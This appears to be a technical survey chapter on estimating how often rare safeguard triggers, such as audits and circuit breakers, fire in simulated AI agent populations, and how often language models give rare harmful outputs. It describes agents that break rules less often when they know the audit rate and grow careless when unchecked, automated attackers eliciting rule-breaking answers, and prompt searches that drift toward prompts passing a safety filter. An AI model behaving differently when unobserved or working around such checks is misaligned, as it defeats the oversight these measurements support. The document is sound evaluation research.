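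In the earlier audit example, agents break a rule in 2 per cent of jobs and audits cover 5 per cent, so one job in 1,000 leads to a fine. To see more fines, the researcher audits half of all jobs and gives each fine a weight of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. But the agents read the new audit rate in their instructions and break the rule in only 0.5 per cent of jobs. Now 0.25 per cent of jobs lead to a fine, and the weighted estimate is 0.025 per cent, a quarter of the true rate of 0.1 per cent.

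More runs make this estimate more precise but do not correct it, because the researcher has measured a different system, in which agents face frequent audits. The usual check, that the weights average to one, does not reveal the problem because the lottery works as assumed in the calculation.

The error is much larger for a safeguard that depends on repeated violations. If the researcher used the same runs to study the five-violation breaker, the estimated freeze rate would be nearly 600 times too low, because agents that offend in 0.5 per cent of rounds hardly ever reach five violations in 50 rounds.

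The altered audit rate can change agents' behaviour through their instructions, their training or their memory of earlier runs. If an agent reacts only to audits within the current run, the weights remain valid in principle, because it would react the same way to those audits in the original simulation. They can still become useless in practice. At a 5 per cent audit rate, 36 per cent of agents complete 20 jobs without an audit. At a 50 per cent rate, about one in a million does, and that agent has a weight of about 376,000. An ordinary sample would therefore contain none of the agents that grow careless when nobody checks them.

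### Partial remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to hold the agents' policies fixed. The researcher trains or instructs the agents under the original probabilities, stops their learning, and only then alters those probabilities. Arief and colleagues do something similar when they test a driving program. The tested car follows another car for 60 seconds, and the method alters only the random changes in the leading car's speed. The tested car still brakes when the leading car does, but its control rule stays the same in the more dangerous traffic. About 1,000 runs, taking 400 seconds, were enough to assess whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million. Plain Monte Carlo would have taken an estimated 3.7 months.

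Agents with a fixed policy do not learn, and learning may be what the researcher wants to study. Simulating them cannot show whether agents would become more careful over months of rare fines or learn to stop one violation short of the threshold. If an agent can still react to events within a run, the weights can also still become enormous.

Another option is to hide the altered rate by leaving 5 per cent in the instructions while auditing half of all jobs. But an agent that sees its own audits can soon tell that something is wrong, because at the stated rate five or more audits in ten jobs would occur only about once in 16,000 cases. Hiding the audits and fines until the end of the run prevents this, but then the agent can't react to being fined. A smaller change, such as auditing 10 per cent of jobs, is harder to notice but produces fewer extra activations.

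It is safer to alter only events that the agents do not know about. If the audit lottery takes place after an agent has finished its last job, the researcher can audit every job without affecting the agent's behaviour. This raises the share of jobs that lead to a fine from 0.1 to 2 per cent, and cuts the number of jobs needed for a 10 per cent error from about 100,000 to 4,900. More auditing cannot raise the share further, because it does not make agents break the rule more often. It also does not help with a breaker that counts violations whether or not an audit finds them. With the lottery at the end, the simulation no longer shows how agents behave after a fine.

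To reach that breaker's threshold, the researcher has to change the agents' own choices. This is valid if the weight includes the probability of each choice under both the original and changed policies. A script provides these probabilities directly. For language models, they come from the probabilities of the generated text, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) addresses this setting. Other agents still see the extra violations and may imitate or avoid the offender, so their policies must also stay the same for any given history.

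If none of these options is acceptable, the researcher can leave the simulation unaltered and extrapolate from its results. Bai and colleagues fitted a curve to the most extreme 0.1 per cent of the unaltered simulation's results. For an event with about a one-in-a-million probability, this reduced the spread of the estimates by roughly 40 per cent compared with plain Monte Carlo. When the probability was one in eight billion, the extrapolations were often wrong by several orders of magnitude.

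A researcher can detect many reactions with little compute by estimating something common, such as the overall violation rate, from both plain and reweighted runs and comparing the results. In the audit example, 5,000 jobs from a plain run contain about 100 violations, while the estimate from the reweighted runs is only 25. A mismatch this large rules out the reweighted estimate, though a match would not prove that agents behave normally in the rare situations that matter.

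Importance sampling can estimate how often a safeguard activates and what it does then, but not how well the threat of it deters agents. Deterrence depends on what agents believe about the original probabilities, so measuring it still requires runs at those probabilities, with and without the safeguard.

### Errors in the simulated model

Even with a perfect proposal, importance sampling estimates the probability in the simulation, not in the real system. If real agents break the rule in 4 per cent of rounds instead of the simulated 2 per cent, an estimate of 0.32 per cent is 15 times too low, however precise it is. This is easy to overlook with importance sampling because the reported error covers only the randomness of the sampling.

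Importance sampling also makes it easy to test the assumed violation rate. The researcher can reuse the windows simulated at a 10 per cent violation rate for any other original rate by recalculating their weights. For a rate of 4 per cent, the weight becomes (0.4)^k × (0.96/0.90)^(50−k). The same 300 windows give estimates of the freeze probability for original rates of 1, 2 and 4 per cent, with errors of about 11, 10 and 8 per cent respectively.

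Beck and Zuev recommend treating uncertain settings as random and averaging over them. If rule-breaking rates of 1, 2 and 4 per cent are equally plausible, the average freeze probability is 1.7 per cent, more than five times the estimate for 2 per cent alone. About 94 per cent of that average comes from the 4 per cent case, so better data on how often real agents break the rule would improve the estimate more than further simulation.

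## Splitting, which reaches the trigger in stages

Importance sampling makes a trigger common by changing the simulation's probabilities, and agents that notice the change may behave differently. In splitting, the researcher instead runs the simulation with its original probabilities, saves the runs that come nearest to the trigger, copies them, and lets each copy continue with new random draws. After a few rounds of copying, the safeguard has activated many times, always in runs that the original simulation could have produced.

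This works because a rare event is often the last in a series of less rare ones. An agent cannot commit five violations without first committing four. Suppose E₁, E₂ and so on up to E_L are such a series, where each event can happen only if the one before it has, and E_L is the trigger. Then:

*P(trigger) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ given E₁) × … × P(E_L given E_(L−1))*

Each factor is much larger than the product, so a modest number of runs is enough to estimate it.

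### Five violations in four stages

One example is the breaker that freezes an agent after five violations in 50 rounds, tested with an agent that breaks the rule in 2 per cent of rounds. The researcher sets levels at two, three, four and five violations and starts with 1,000 ordinary windows. On average, 264 of them reach two violations, and the program saves the state of each in the round of its second violation. It then starts 1,000 new runs from randomly chosen saved states and plays out the rest of each window with fresh random numbers. It repeats these steps at three violations and again at four.

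| Stage | Runs started | Runs that reach the next level | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to two violations | 1,000 | 264 | 0.264 |
| Two to three | 1,000 | 297 | 0.297 |
| Three to four | 1,000 | 226 | 0.226 |
| Four to five (freeze) | 1,000 | 181 | 0.181 |

Multiplying the fractions gives 0.264 × 0.297 × 0.226 × 0.181 = 0.0032, the same 0.32 per cent as the binomial formula.

The 4,000 runs contain 181 freezes, whereas 4,000 plain windows would contain about 13. But many of the 181 descend from the same saved state and so share part of their history. Together they estimate the freeze rate only as precisely as about 38 independent freezes would, with a relative error of 16 per cent. Reducing the error to 10 per cent takes about 2,600 runs per stage. Later runs are short because they start partway through the window, so the total is about 210,000 agent-rounds. For this breaker, plain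 Monte Carlo needs about seven times as many (1.55 million), while importance sampling with a well-chosen proposal, one with a violation rate of 10 per cent, needs about a fourteenth as many (15,000).

Splitting's advantage over plain Monte Carlo grows as the event becomes rarer. Beck and Zuev give an approximate formula for subset simulation, a close relative of splitting. For an event with probability p, subset simulation needs fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo by a factor of 0.03/p, divided by the square of log₁₀(1/p). When p is 0.32 per cent, the factor is only 1.5. If the breaker tripped at eight violations, which happens in 6.5 windows per million, the factor would be about 170.

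Splitting also helps with the second question, what the safeguard does when it activates. All the freezes in the last stage have equal weight, so the researcher can average their outcomes directly. A better method is to copy each run again when the breaker trips, then continue one copy with the freeze and the other without it. The two copies have identical histories, so the average difference between them estimates the safeguard's effect when it activates. The error calculation should treat freezes with a common ancestor as a group.

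### Versions of the method

The simplest version makes a fixed number of copies at each level and divides the parent's weight among them. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) gives the estimate as the number of runs that reach the event, divided by the number of starting runs and by the number of copies made at each level. Dean and Dupuis prove that such estimates are unbiased if the copies' weights add up, on average, to their parent's weight. They also point out that these weights, unlike the likelihood ratios in importance sampling, cannot exceed one.

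The number of runs is harder to control. If a quarter of runs reach each level and the program makes ten copies of each run that does, the number of runs grows 2.5-fold per level and nearly 10,000-fold over ten levels. With two copies, it halves at each level and soon falls to zero. Fixed-effort splitting, the version in the example above, avoids both problems by starting the same number of runs in every stage.

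RESTART copies a run whenever it crosses a level and deletes a copy that falls back below the level where it was created. The parent run can continue below that level, so the simulation always has at least one run left. *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees* (Budde, Biagi and colleagues, 2019) explains that RESTART was designed for long-run averages, such as the share of time a system is out of order, so it could estimate the share of time that a marketplace is halted.

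Subset simulation chooses its levels as it goes, usually so that a tenth of the runs pass each one. In its standard form, it makes small changes to all the random inputs of a successful run, rather than continuing a saved run, and keeps the new version if it still reaches the level. Beck and Zuev note that this can vary uncertain settings, such as an agent's violation rate, which a split copy has to inherit from its parent. But the researcher must control every random input, which is often impossible with a language model hosted by another company.

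### Why splitting suits language-model agents

Splitting treats the simulation as a black box that can save its state, copy it and resume. Unlike reweighting, it doesn't require knowing the probabilities of agents' choices.

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) shows that this is practical with language-model agents. The system, built at IBM, tests customer service agents in conversations with a simulated user. Before each user message, it saves the conversation, the agent's state, the state of the tools and the random seed, so it can return to a promising point and continue with a different message. It found 16.2 failures per 100,000 tokens of agent output with eight full conversations and four such branches, compared with 13.6 with twelve full conversations.

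These figures don't estimate how often agents fail in normal use. The system generates three alternative user messages and picks the one least like the original, which makes unusual conversations more common, and the figures aren't corrected for this. To turn this into splitting, the researcher would let the simulated user reply as usual and copy only the conversations that come closest to the event. Each copy would need a new random seed, since reusing the old one could make it repeat the conversation it was copied from.

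In a simulated marketplace, the saved state must include every agent's memory, the shared databases and the safeguard's counters. Copying only the agent closest to a freeze isn't enough if other agents react to what that agent does. A simulation that sends real emails or calls live services is harder to split, because restoring a saved state doesn't undo what happened outside the program.

Splitting also keeps the real odds, so agents don't react to altered ones. If the instructions mention a 5 per cent audit rate, audits do cover 5 per cent of jobs, and an agent that grows careless after a long spell without an audit does so as often as it would in an ordinary run. But agents must not carry memories from one copy of a run to another, or they would learn from an unusually eventful set of histories.

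### Splitting in epidemic models

In an epidemic, as in a population of agents, what happens to one member changes the risks for others. Clémençon and colleagues applied splitting to several epidemic models, the largest of which was fitted to data on HIV in Cuba and included contact tracing. They estimated the probability that an epidemic would reach a given total size, using 1,000 paths per estimate. For comparison, they ran a million plain simulations and divided them into 1,000 batches of 1,000.

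| Total size reached | Plain estimate, per million (spread) | Splitting estimate, per million (spread) | Plain batches with no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,500 | 3,400 (1,800) | 3,500 (1,700) | 2.4% |
| 8,800 | 170 (400) | 150 (300) | 84.4% |
| 9,000 | 14 (120) | 4.3 (44) | 98.6% |

The last column shows that 1,000 plain runs give a poor estimate for the rarest event. Splitting didn't do much better. At the highest threshold, its estimate was less than a third of the plain one, and its spread was ten times its estimate. Estimates from a second version of the algorithm varied more than those from plain Monte Carlo at all three thresholds. These results show only that the method can run on a large interacting population, not that it saves much computation there, although Clémençon and colleagues call it "quite promising".

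Their choice of levels may be partly to blame. They kept the best 1 per cent of paths at each stage, so 1,000 new paths descended from only ten. They chose this setting because its results agreed best with plain Monte Carlo in a model of a smallpox outbreak among 120 people. Importance sampling fared worse on that outbreak, putting the probability at 0.16 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent for plain Monte Carlo. Its likelihood ratios were also so hard to compute that the team dropped the method for the Cuban model.

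A simpler epidemic model shows that splitting can give misleading estimates when its settings are poor. Plain Monte Carlo put the probability of at least 90 infections within ten generations at 1.44 per cent. All four versions of splitting that kept half the paths at each step gave about 0.1 per cent. Their spread was only a quarter to a third of the estimate, so the output gave no sign that the estimate was 14 times too low. Versions that kept 95 per cent of the paths gave 1.40 to 1.42 per cent. Clémençon and colleagues attribute the failure to selecting too strictly when the number of steps is fixed.

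They advise choosing levels so that the factors in the product are about equal. The four levels in the breaker example come close to this, with factors between 18 and 30 per cent. Using only three and five violations as levels would raise the number of agent-rounds needed for a 10 per cent error from 210,000 to about 320,000.

### Measuring how near a run has come

Counting violations can be a poor measure of how close an agent is to a freeze because it ignores the rounds left in the window. An agent with four violations and one round left has a 2 per cent chance of being frozen. An agent with three violations and 40 rounds left has a 19 per cent chance but is placed a level lower. If all runs at a level had the same chance of going on to a freeze, about 1,300 runs per stage would be enough for a 10 per cent error, half the actual number.

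Budde and colleagues suggest a score for a similar problem, getting three heads in eight coin flips: multiply the number of heads so far by the number of flips left. The equivalent score for violations and rounds ranks the two agents above correctly but misranks others. An agent with two violations and 48 rounds left would score 96 with a 7 per cent chance of a freeze, while one with four violations and ten rounds left would score 40 with an 18 per cent chance.

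The ideal measure is the probability of reaching the trigger from the current state. But at the start of a run, that probability is the number the researcher wants to estimate, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out for language models. The researcher therefore has to use an approximation, perhaps one fitted to trial runs.

Budde and colleagues build their measure of progress toward failure from the structure of the system. If a failure requires several parts to fail together, they put each part's progress on the same scale and add up the results. If any one part failing is enough, they use the progress of the part that is furthest along. SWARM's breaker trips on either toxicity or violations, so a suitable measure would be the larger of the two after dividing each by its threshold.

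The choice of measure can greatly affect accuracy. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used subset simulation to estimate how often an image classifier misreads handwritten digits. A measure learned from examples of failures and successes reduced the average error 400- to 500-fold compared with a hand-made measure, even after they had tuned the hand-made one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies a related method to generated text and reports relative errors of 11 to 45 per cent, depending on the measure.

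### Copies that stay alike and triggers without stages

Copies are useful only if they can turn out differently. If a language model is set to always choose the most probable word, each copy will usually repeat its parent's behaviour until some other random event intervenes. Copies also inherit any plan the agent has written into its memory, and those made near the end of a window have little time to diverge.

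Splitting helps least when the cause of the trigger is settled before the first level. An example is the faulty update that, in three windows out of 1,000, makes an agent break the rule in every round. Splitting can copy a window that has the faulty update, but it can't make such windows more common, because the update comes before any copying. A first stage of 1,000 windows contains three with the update on average, and in 5 per cent of cases it contains none. Getting the error down to 10 per cent would take about 8,000 windows in the first stage alone. Simulating windows with and without the update separately, then combining the results in the proportions 0.003 and 0.997, takes less computation, but it requires knowing about the update in advance.

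Some triggers have no useful stages. Budde and colleagues require the rare event to break down into a nested sequence of less rare ones. If an agent forfeits its stake for a single, sudden theft, there may be no earlier stage at which to copy the run. If theft occurs once in a million jobs and nothing in the simulation makes it more likely in some situations than in others, splitting is no better than plain Monte Carlo. But if agents usually probe for weaknesses before stealing, the probing can serve as a level.

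A random audit has one intermediate stage, the violation, if the lottery takes place after the job. The researcher can save the 2 per cent of jobs with a violation and repeat the 5 per cent lottery many times for each. This produces more fines to study, but violations remain as rare as before.

### Timers and sliding windows

In a sliding window, violations expire one by one rather than all at once as in a fixed window, so agents with equal counts can have very different chances of reaching the trigger. Suppose two agents have four violations each, and the oldest expires in two rounds for one agent and in 40 for the other. The first has a 4 per cent chance of committing a fifth violation before its oldest expires, and the second has a 55 per cent chance. Splitting based on the count alone would copy both equally often.

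Engineers face the same difficulty with equipment that fails and is repaired after varying lengths of time. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) warns that splitting is ineffective for events that depend on unlikely timing if its measure of nearness ignores the timers. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, July 2026) gives a small example with mains power and a backup supply. The system fails only if the backup fails before the mains. The quickest way for this to happen is for the backup to fail twice, each time after an unusually short period, while the mains lasts unusually long, so the number of broken parts reveals little about whether the system is about to fail.

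Several remedies were each tested for 20 minutes of computing time on a larger system whose failure probability is about 5 in 10 million.

| Method | Half-width of the 95% interval, per 10 million |
|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 1.4 |
| Splitting that ignores timers | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Splitting that reads timers | about 0.3 |
| The same, with the best extra steps | 0.03 |

Splitting that ignored the timers was therefore no better than plain Monte Carlo. The best method gave an interval about 45 times narrower. Plain Monte Carlo would need roughly 2,000 times as much computing time to match it.

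The best method included two extra steps. A simulation normally decides how long a part will last when the part starts working, so all copies of the run made later inherit the same failure time. In the first step, Dengler and colleagues redraw the remaining time, taking account of how long the part has already lasted. This lets the copies diverge without changing the probabilities. The second step stops any run that can no longer reach the event before the time limit.

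Both steps also work in agent simulations. If the program decides in advance when an agent's next task or software update will arrive, it can redraw that time for each copy. If an agent has one violation and three rounds left in a fixed window, it cannot reach five violations, so the program can stop the run and record a failure. For a sliding window, the measure of nearness should include the number of violations and the age of each.

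### Splitting and safeguards for AI agents

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied splitting to an audit, a stake or a circuit breaker for AI agents. The closest work is probably by Wang, Dong and colleagues, who also estimate how often a language model breaks its safety rules across a large group of users, including a few hostile ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses splitting for rare model outputs. Neither study simulates a safeguard that changes what agents do next.

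Researchers who test circuit breakers for agents usually make the trigger easy to meet. The breaker in *Maat* (2026), a system for checking work that agents pass to one another, never tripped on a healthy workflow and always tripped on an agent designed to fail repeatedly. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) simulates fleets of 10 to 1,000 agents and includes a breaker that halts the fleet when observed losses reach a limit. Final losses were 1.03 times the limit when loss data reached the breaker immediately, and 2.2 times the limit when the data arrived 50 time steps late. These tests show what a breaker does once it trips, but not how often it would trip in ordinary use.

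Johnson's graduated sanctions would be a good first case for splitting. Copying the scripted agents takes little compute, and the rules already define the levels: one violation, two violations, a warning, a limit on activity, a suspension and a ban. The researcher would save the whole population whenever any agent reached a new level. If 5 per cent of the runs at each of four stages reached the next level, 1,000 runs per stage would be enough to observe an event that occurs about six times in a million runs.

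It would also be informative if no run got past one of the levels. If many agents committed two violations but none of thousands of copies committed a third, the researcher could inspect those copies to see what was holding the agents back. Thirty complete runs without a sanction can't show where agents are prevented from reaching one.

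## Rare-event estimates on language models

Researchers who apply importance sampling and splitting to language models mostly estimate how often one model produces a certain kind of output, which is simpler than estimating when a safeguard activates. These estimates still matter for safeguards because many triggers depend on how often agents misbehave. The experiments also show how much computation the methods save on real models and how hard it is to check an estimate of something that almost never happens.

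### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, chose a problem small enough that they could find the answers by brute force. They fed random strings of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) to small models with one, two or four layers. Each string came from a fixed distribution, such as random English words or pieces of Python code. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next.

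"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" measured the true probabilities of output tokens on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method then had only 2^16 (65,536) model calls, with which plain Monte Carlo would usually find no input that produces the chosen token.

Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that made the token more likely and sampled around them, was the most accurate method. The main alternative used the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. It split each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts, then recombined the parts in every possible pair, as if they were independent. This turned 65,536 recorded activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The method was less accurate, but unlike importance sampling,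 it can give a positive estimate even when nobody can find an input that produces the token.

Many estimates were zero, which Wu and Hilton's scoring rule could not handle, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that nobody has those probabilities in practice. It proposes a score that gives a zero estimate a large but finite penalty and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

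Which method scores better depends on how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. With roughly equal penalties, splitting applied to the activations beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, recombination could score better because it tends to overestimate. An operator considering removing an idle circuit breaker has most to lose from underestimating how often it activates, while someone budgeting for interruptions may care more about overestimates.

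### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) test a model on a small set of queries and extrapolate to a much larger set. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is informative even if no bad answer has appeared yet. A query with a one in 10,000 chance is more worrying than one with a one in a billion chance, although both would probably pass a single test.

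Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries rises. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n,

*−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)*

and fit the constants C and k to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose Q is one in a million for n = 100 and one in 10,000 for n = 1,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, so it should shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase. At n = 100,000 the forecast is about 1.7 per cent.

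The team tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 and two base models. In most tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to compute. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the extreme-value method.

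The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, although 72 per cent of forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02.

Results were better when the behaviour was more common. In a smaller test, the team sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term, and the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. The team also tested multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, under up to 100,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). For these questions, the error in the highest probability averaged 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve method.

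Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n queries once. This chance can be high even if no single query is particularly risky, because small probabilities add up. The largest forecasts covered 500,000 queries.

In all of these tests, the small and large sets came from the same source. The forecasts therefore don't cover users who change their queries after seeing the model's answers. They also depend heavily on the particular test set, since only ten values determine the line.

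### Rare answers to a single query

Other researchers hold the query fixed and estimate the elicitation probability, which Jones and colleagues found took a lot of computation to measure by repeated sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first show why one answer per query is too few. They put 313 harmful requests to five models. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests and Qwen to 64 per cent.

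Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid taking 10,000 samples every time. Their proposal distribution is a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. To keep the importance weights stable, they can blend the copy's word probabilities with the original's, or switch to the original model after the first few words. They choose the settings with the cross-entropy method.

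The estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match those from 10,000 plain samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But an event that rare occurs, on average, only once in the 10,000 reference samples. Even for a probability of one in 1,000, ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples give a 95 per cent interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 per thousand. The comparison also excludes requests for which the reference estimate was zero. Some of the published estimates, including one of five in a trillion, are far too small for the comparison to check.

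*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* addresses this weakness by choosing events whose probability is easier to calculate. In the main tests, the event is a particular token appearing anywhere in the model's output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step, so the researchers can add up the target token's probabilities along ordinary outputs until it appears. Every output therefore contributes to the reference value, even if it never contains the token. For the rarest events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion, the reference values have a relative error of about 1 per cent.

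The same method would help with the scripted agents in the five-violation breaker example. The researcher can add 0.02 for every round that begins with the agent at four violations, instead of waiting for the fifth. About five times as many windows then contribute to the estimate.

To make its estimates, iterative unalignment trains a modified copy of the model to produce the event more often, and penalises it for straying too far from the original. Training doesn't require examples of the event, but it needs a measurable signal that tends to rise with it. If the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal could be the probability of the delete command, since the event can't happen without it.

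On token events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo, including training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95 per cent of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. These events have no safety significance in themselves. The researchers chose them because it is very difficult to construct events that are realistic, rare and verifiable.

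A third approach edits finished texts. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) cut a text at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favours unusual texts. They repeat this with several strengths of that preference and combine the results with weights. They tested the method on a small model trained on children's stories, asking, among other things, how often it writes something very hard to read. Small edits seldom turn an ordinary text into a completely different kind of text, and in a comparison run for the iterative unalignment paper, the method found no cases of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

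### How much splitting saved

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* uses a form of splitting that does not alter the model. The method generates many answers in parallel and pauses at checkpoints to sort the unfinished ones into groups. It then copies answers in sparse groups and removes some from crowded ones. Each group's total weight stays the same, so the estimate is unbiased however the groups are chosen.

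The way drafts are grouped greatly affects efficiency. In a test on toxic children's stories, the event had a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. The best version grouped early drafts by the model's internal activations and later ones by a toxicity score, and was 2.2 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was only 0.38 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo, and random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient. Early in a story, the toxicity score is a poor predictor of how the story will end.

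The average over 40 runs of the best version was within 5 per cent of the reference, but a single run was unreliable because the standard deviation between runs was about 1.5 times the probability being estimated.

The paper also ran the method of Angell and colleagues on this task. The spread of its estimates implies an efficiency of about 0.6 times that of plain Monte Carlo, compared with the 10 to 20 times that Angell and colleagues found in their own tests. A rival team ran this comparison, with a much smaller model and a rarer event, so it doesn't overturn the original result, but it suggests that efficiency gains on one task don't reliably predict gains on another.

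Splitting had a clearer advantage when the definition of the event changed after sampling. The researchers lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 and reused the old samples. The two methods that rely on a proposal distribution then underestimated the new probability by about 60 per cent, because they had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The weighted ensemble's errors were between 1 and 14 per cent. An operator who might lower a breaker's threshold could likewise reuse splitting runs made for the old threshold to estimate the new activation rate.

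### Hostile users and random prompts

*SCARCE* (Wang et al.) estimates the rate of rule-breaking answers for a population of users (a "fleet") in which a fraction η are hostile. An automated attacker makes up to 20 attempts per task, and a second model, Llama-Guard, judges the answers. Subset simulation then uses the judge's internal activations to measure how near each answer is to a failure.

For fleets with η between one in 1,000 and one in ten, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6 per cent on average. But the reference values are uncertain by 27.9 per cent, so this agreement can't establish that the estimates are accurate to 2.6 per cent. The estimates also depend on a correction factor that the team calculates from labelled failures. When they applied the factor from one style of attack to another, the error rose to about 42 per cent. Recalculating the factor, which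 requires labelled examples of the new attack, reduced the error to 2.9 per cent.

Wang and colleagues model the fleet by multiplying the success rate under attack, 5 to 25 per cent, by η, the share of users who are hostile. If one user in 1,000 is hostile, this gives 5 to 25 failures per 100,000 answers. They assume that ordinary users cause practically no failures and that no user affects another.

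*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that requires the least access to the model. It needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are secret. A small open model helps generate random prompts, and subset simulation adjusts them in stages towards prompts that cause extreme behaviour. The team studied extremely long answers and answers stuck in repetition, both of which waste computing power.

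GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting reached 20,000 tokens on about 1.3 per cent of the random prompts, an estimate that took 1,900 evaluations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort did so on about 0.03 per cent, an estimate that took 3,700. By Beck and Zuev's approximate formula, subset simulation would need about a seventh as many evaluations as plain Monte Carlo for the Claude estimate, but no fewer for GPT-5.4, because the event isn't rare enough.

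The low Claude figure was partly due to another safeguard, the provider's safety filter, which blocked 73 per cent of the initial prompts. A blocked prompt can't produce a long answer. By the last stage, the simulation had moved towards prompts that pass the filter, and about 30 per cent were blocked.

Eshra and colleagues compared their method with plain Monte Carlo in four settings, and the average estimates fell within the 95 per cent interval each time. They stress that the probabilities describe their artificial prompts, not real use. Generating the prompts with a different small model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude.

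### What each method needs

| Study | Access required | Reported saving over plain Monte Carlo | Check against a known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Model weights | Not given as a ratio | 4.3 billion random inputs |
| Jones and colleagues | Output probabilities or many repeated answers | Forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many queries | Larger sets of queries from the same source |
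| Angell and colleagues | Model weights | 10 to 20 times | 10,000 answers per query |
| *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* | Model weights | Over 800 times for the rarest token events | Precise reference values down to one in a billion |
| *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* | Internal activations for the best version | Up to 2.2 times in the toxic-story test | About a million stories |
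| Wang and colleagues | Answers, plus the judge's activations | Not measured on language models | Attack success rates multiplied by η |
| Eshra and colleagues | Answers only | Not given as a ratio | Plain Monte Carlo in four settings |

The largest saving comes from the method with the fullest access to the model, on events chosen because they are easy to verify. Savings grow with rarity, so if one method saves 800 times on events with odds of one in a hundred million and another saves 10 times on events with odds of one in 10,000, that doesn't show which method is better. An operator whose agents run on another company's model can use only methods that work from the model's answers, or from its probabilities if the company supplies them.

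### From one model to a population of agents

None of these studies simulates agents that affect one another. Their results could be used to estimate how often a single agent misbehaves, and that rate could be put into a larger simulation, but a trigger that needs several violations magnifies any error in the rate, as in the breaker example. Suppose an agent's true violation rate is 2 per cent and the estimate is 0.2 per cent. That estimate is within a factor of ten, which would count as a success in the tests by Jones and colleagues, but the estimated probability of five violations in 50 rounds would be about 50,000 times too low.

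The rate may also change once agents talk to one another, because each agent's query is then whatever the others have just written, and small differences in wording can affect the rate. When Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the harmful requests without trying to defeat the safety training, the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in 7 million to one in 700. A violation rate measured with a fixed set of prompts could be just as far from the rate in a busy marketplace.

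Angell and colleagues give, but don't test, a formula for extending their method to conversations. It multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the model's turns and uses a simulated user for the replies. With ten agents and 500 rounds, the product could have 5,000 factors, and the weights would probably become useless unless the researcher altered only a few turns. Splitting avoids that problem but still takes a lot of computation. If each agent makes one model call per round, 3,700 complete runs, matching the number of evaluations Eshra and colleagues ran on Claude, would take 18.5 million calls.

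A precise rate for one agent also leaves out the correlation between agents, which strongly affects how often a marketplace-wide breaker trips. Jones and colleagues' formula for the chance of at least one harmful answer assumes that the answers are independent. That is reasonable for separate conversations but not for agents that share a memory or a faulty update.

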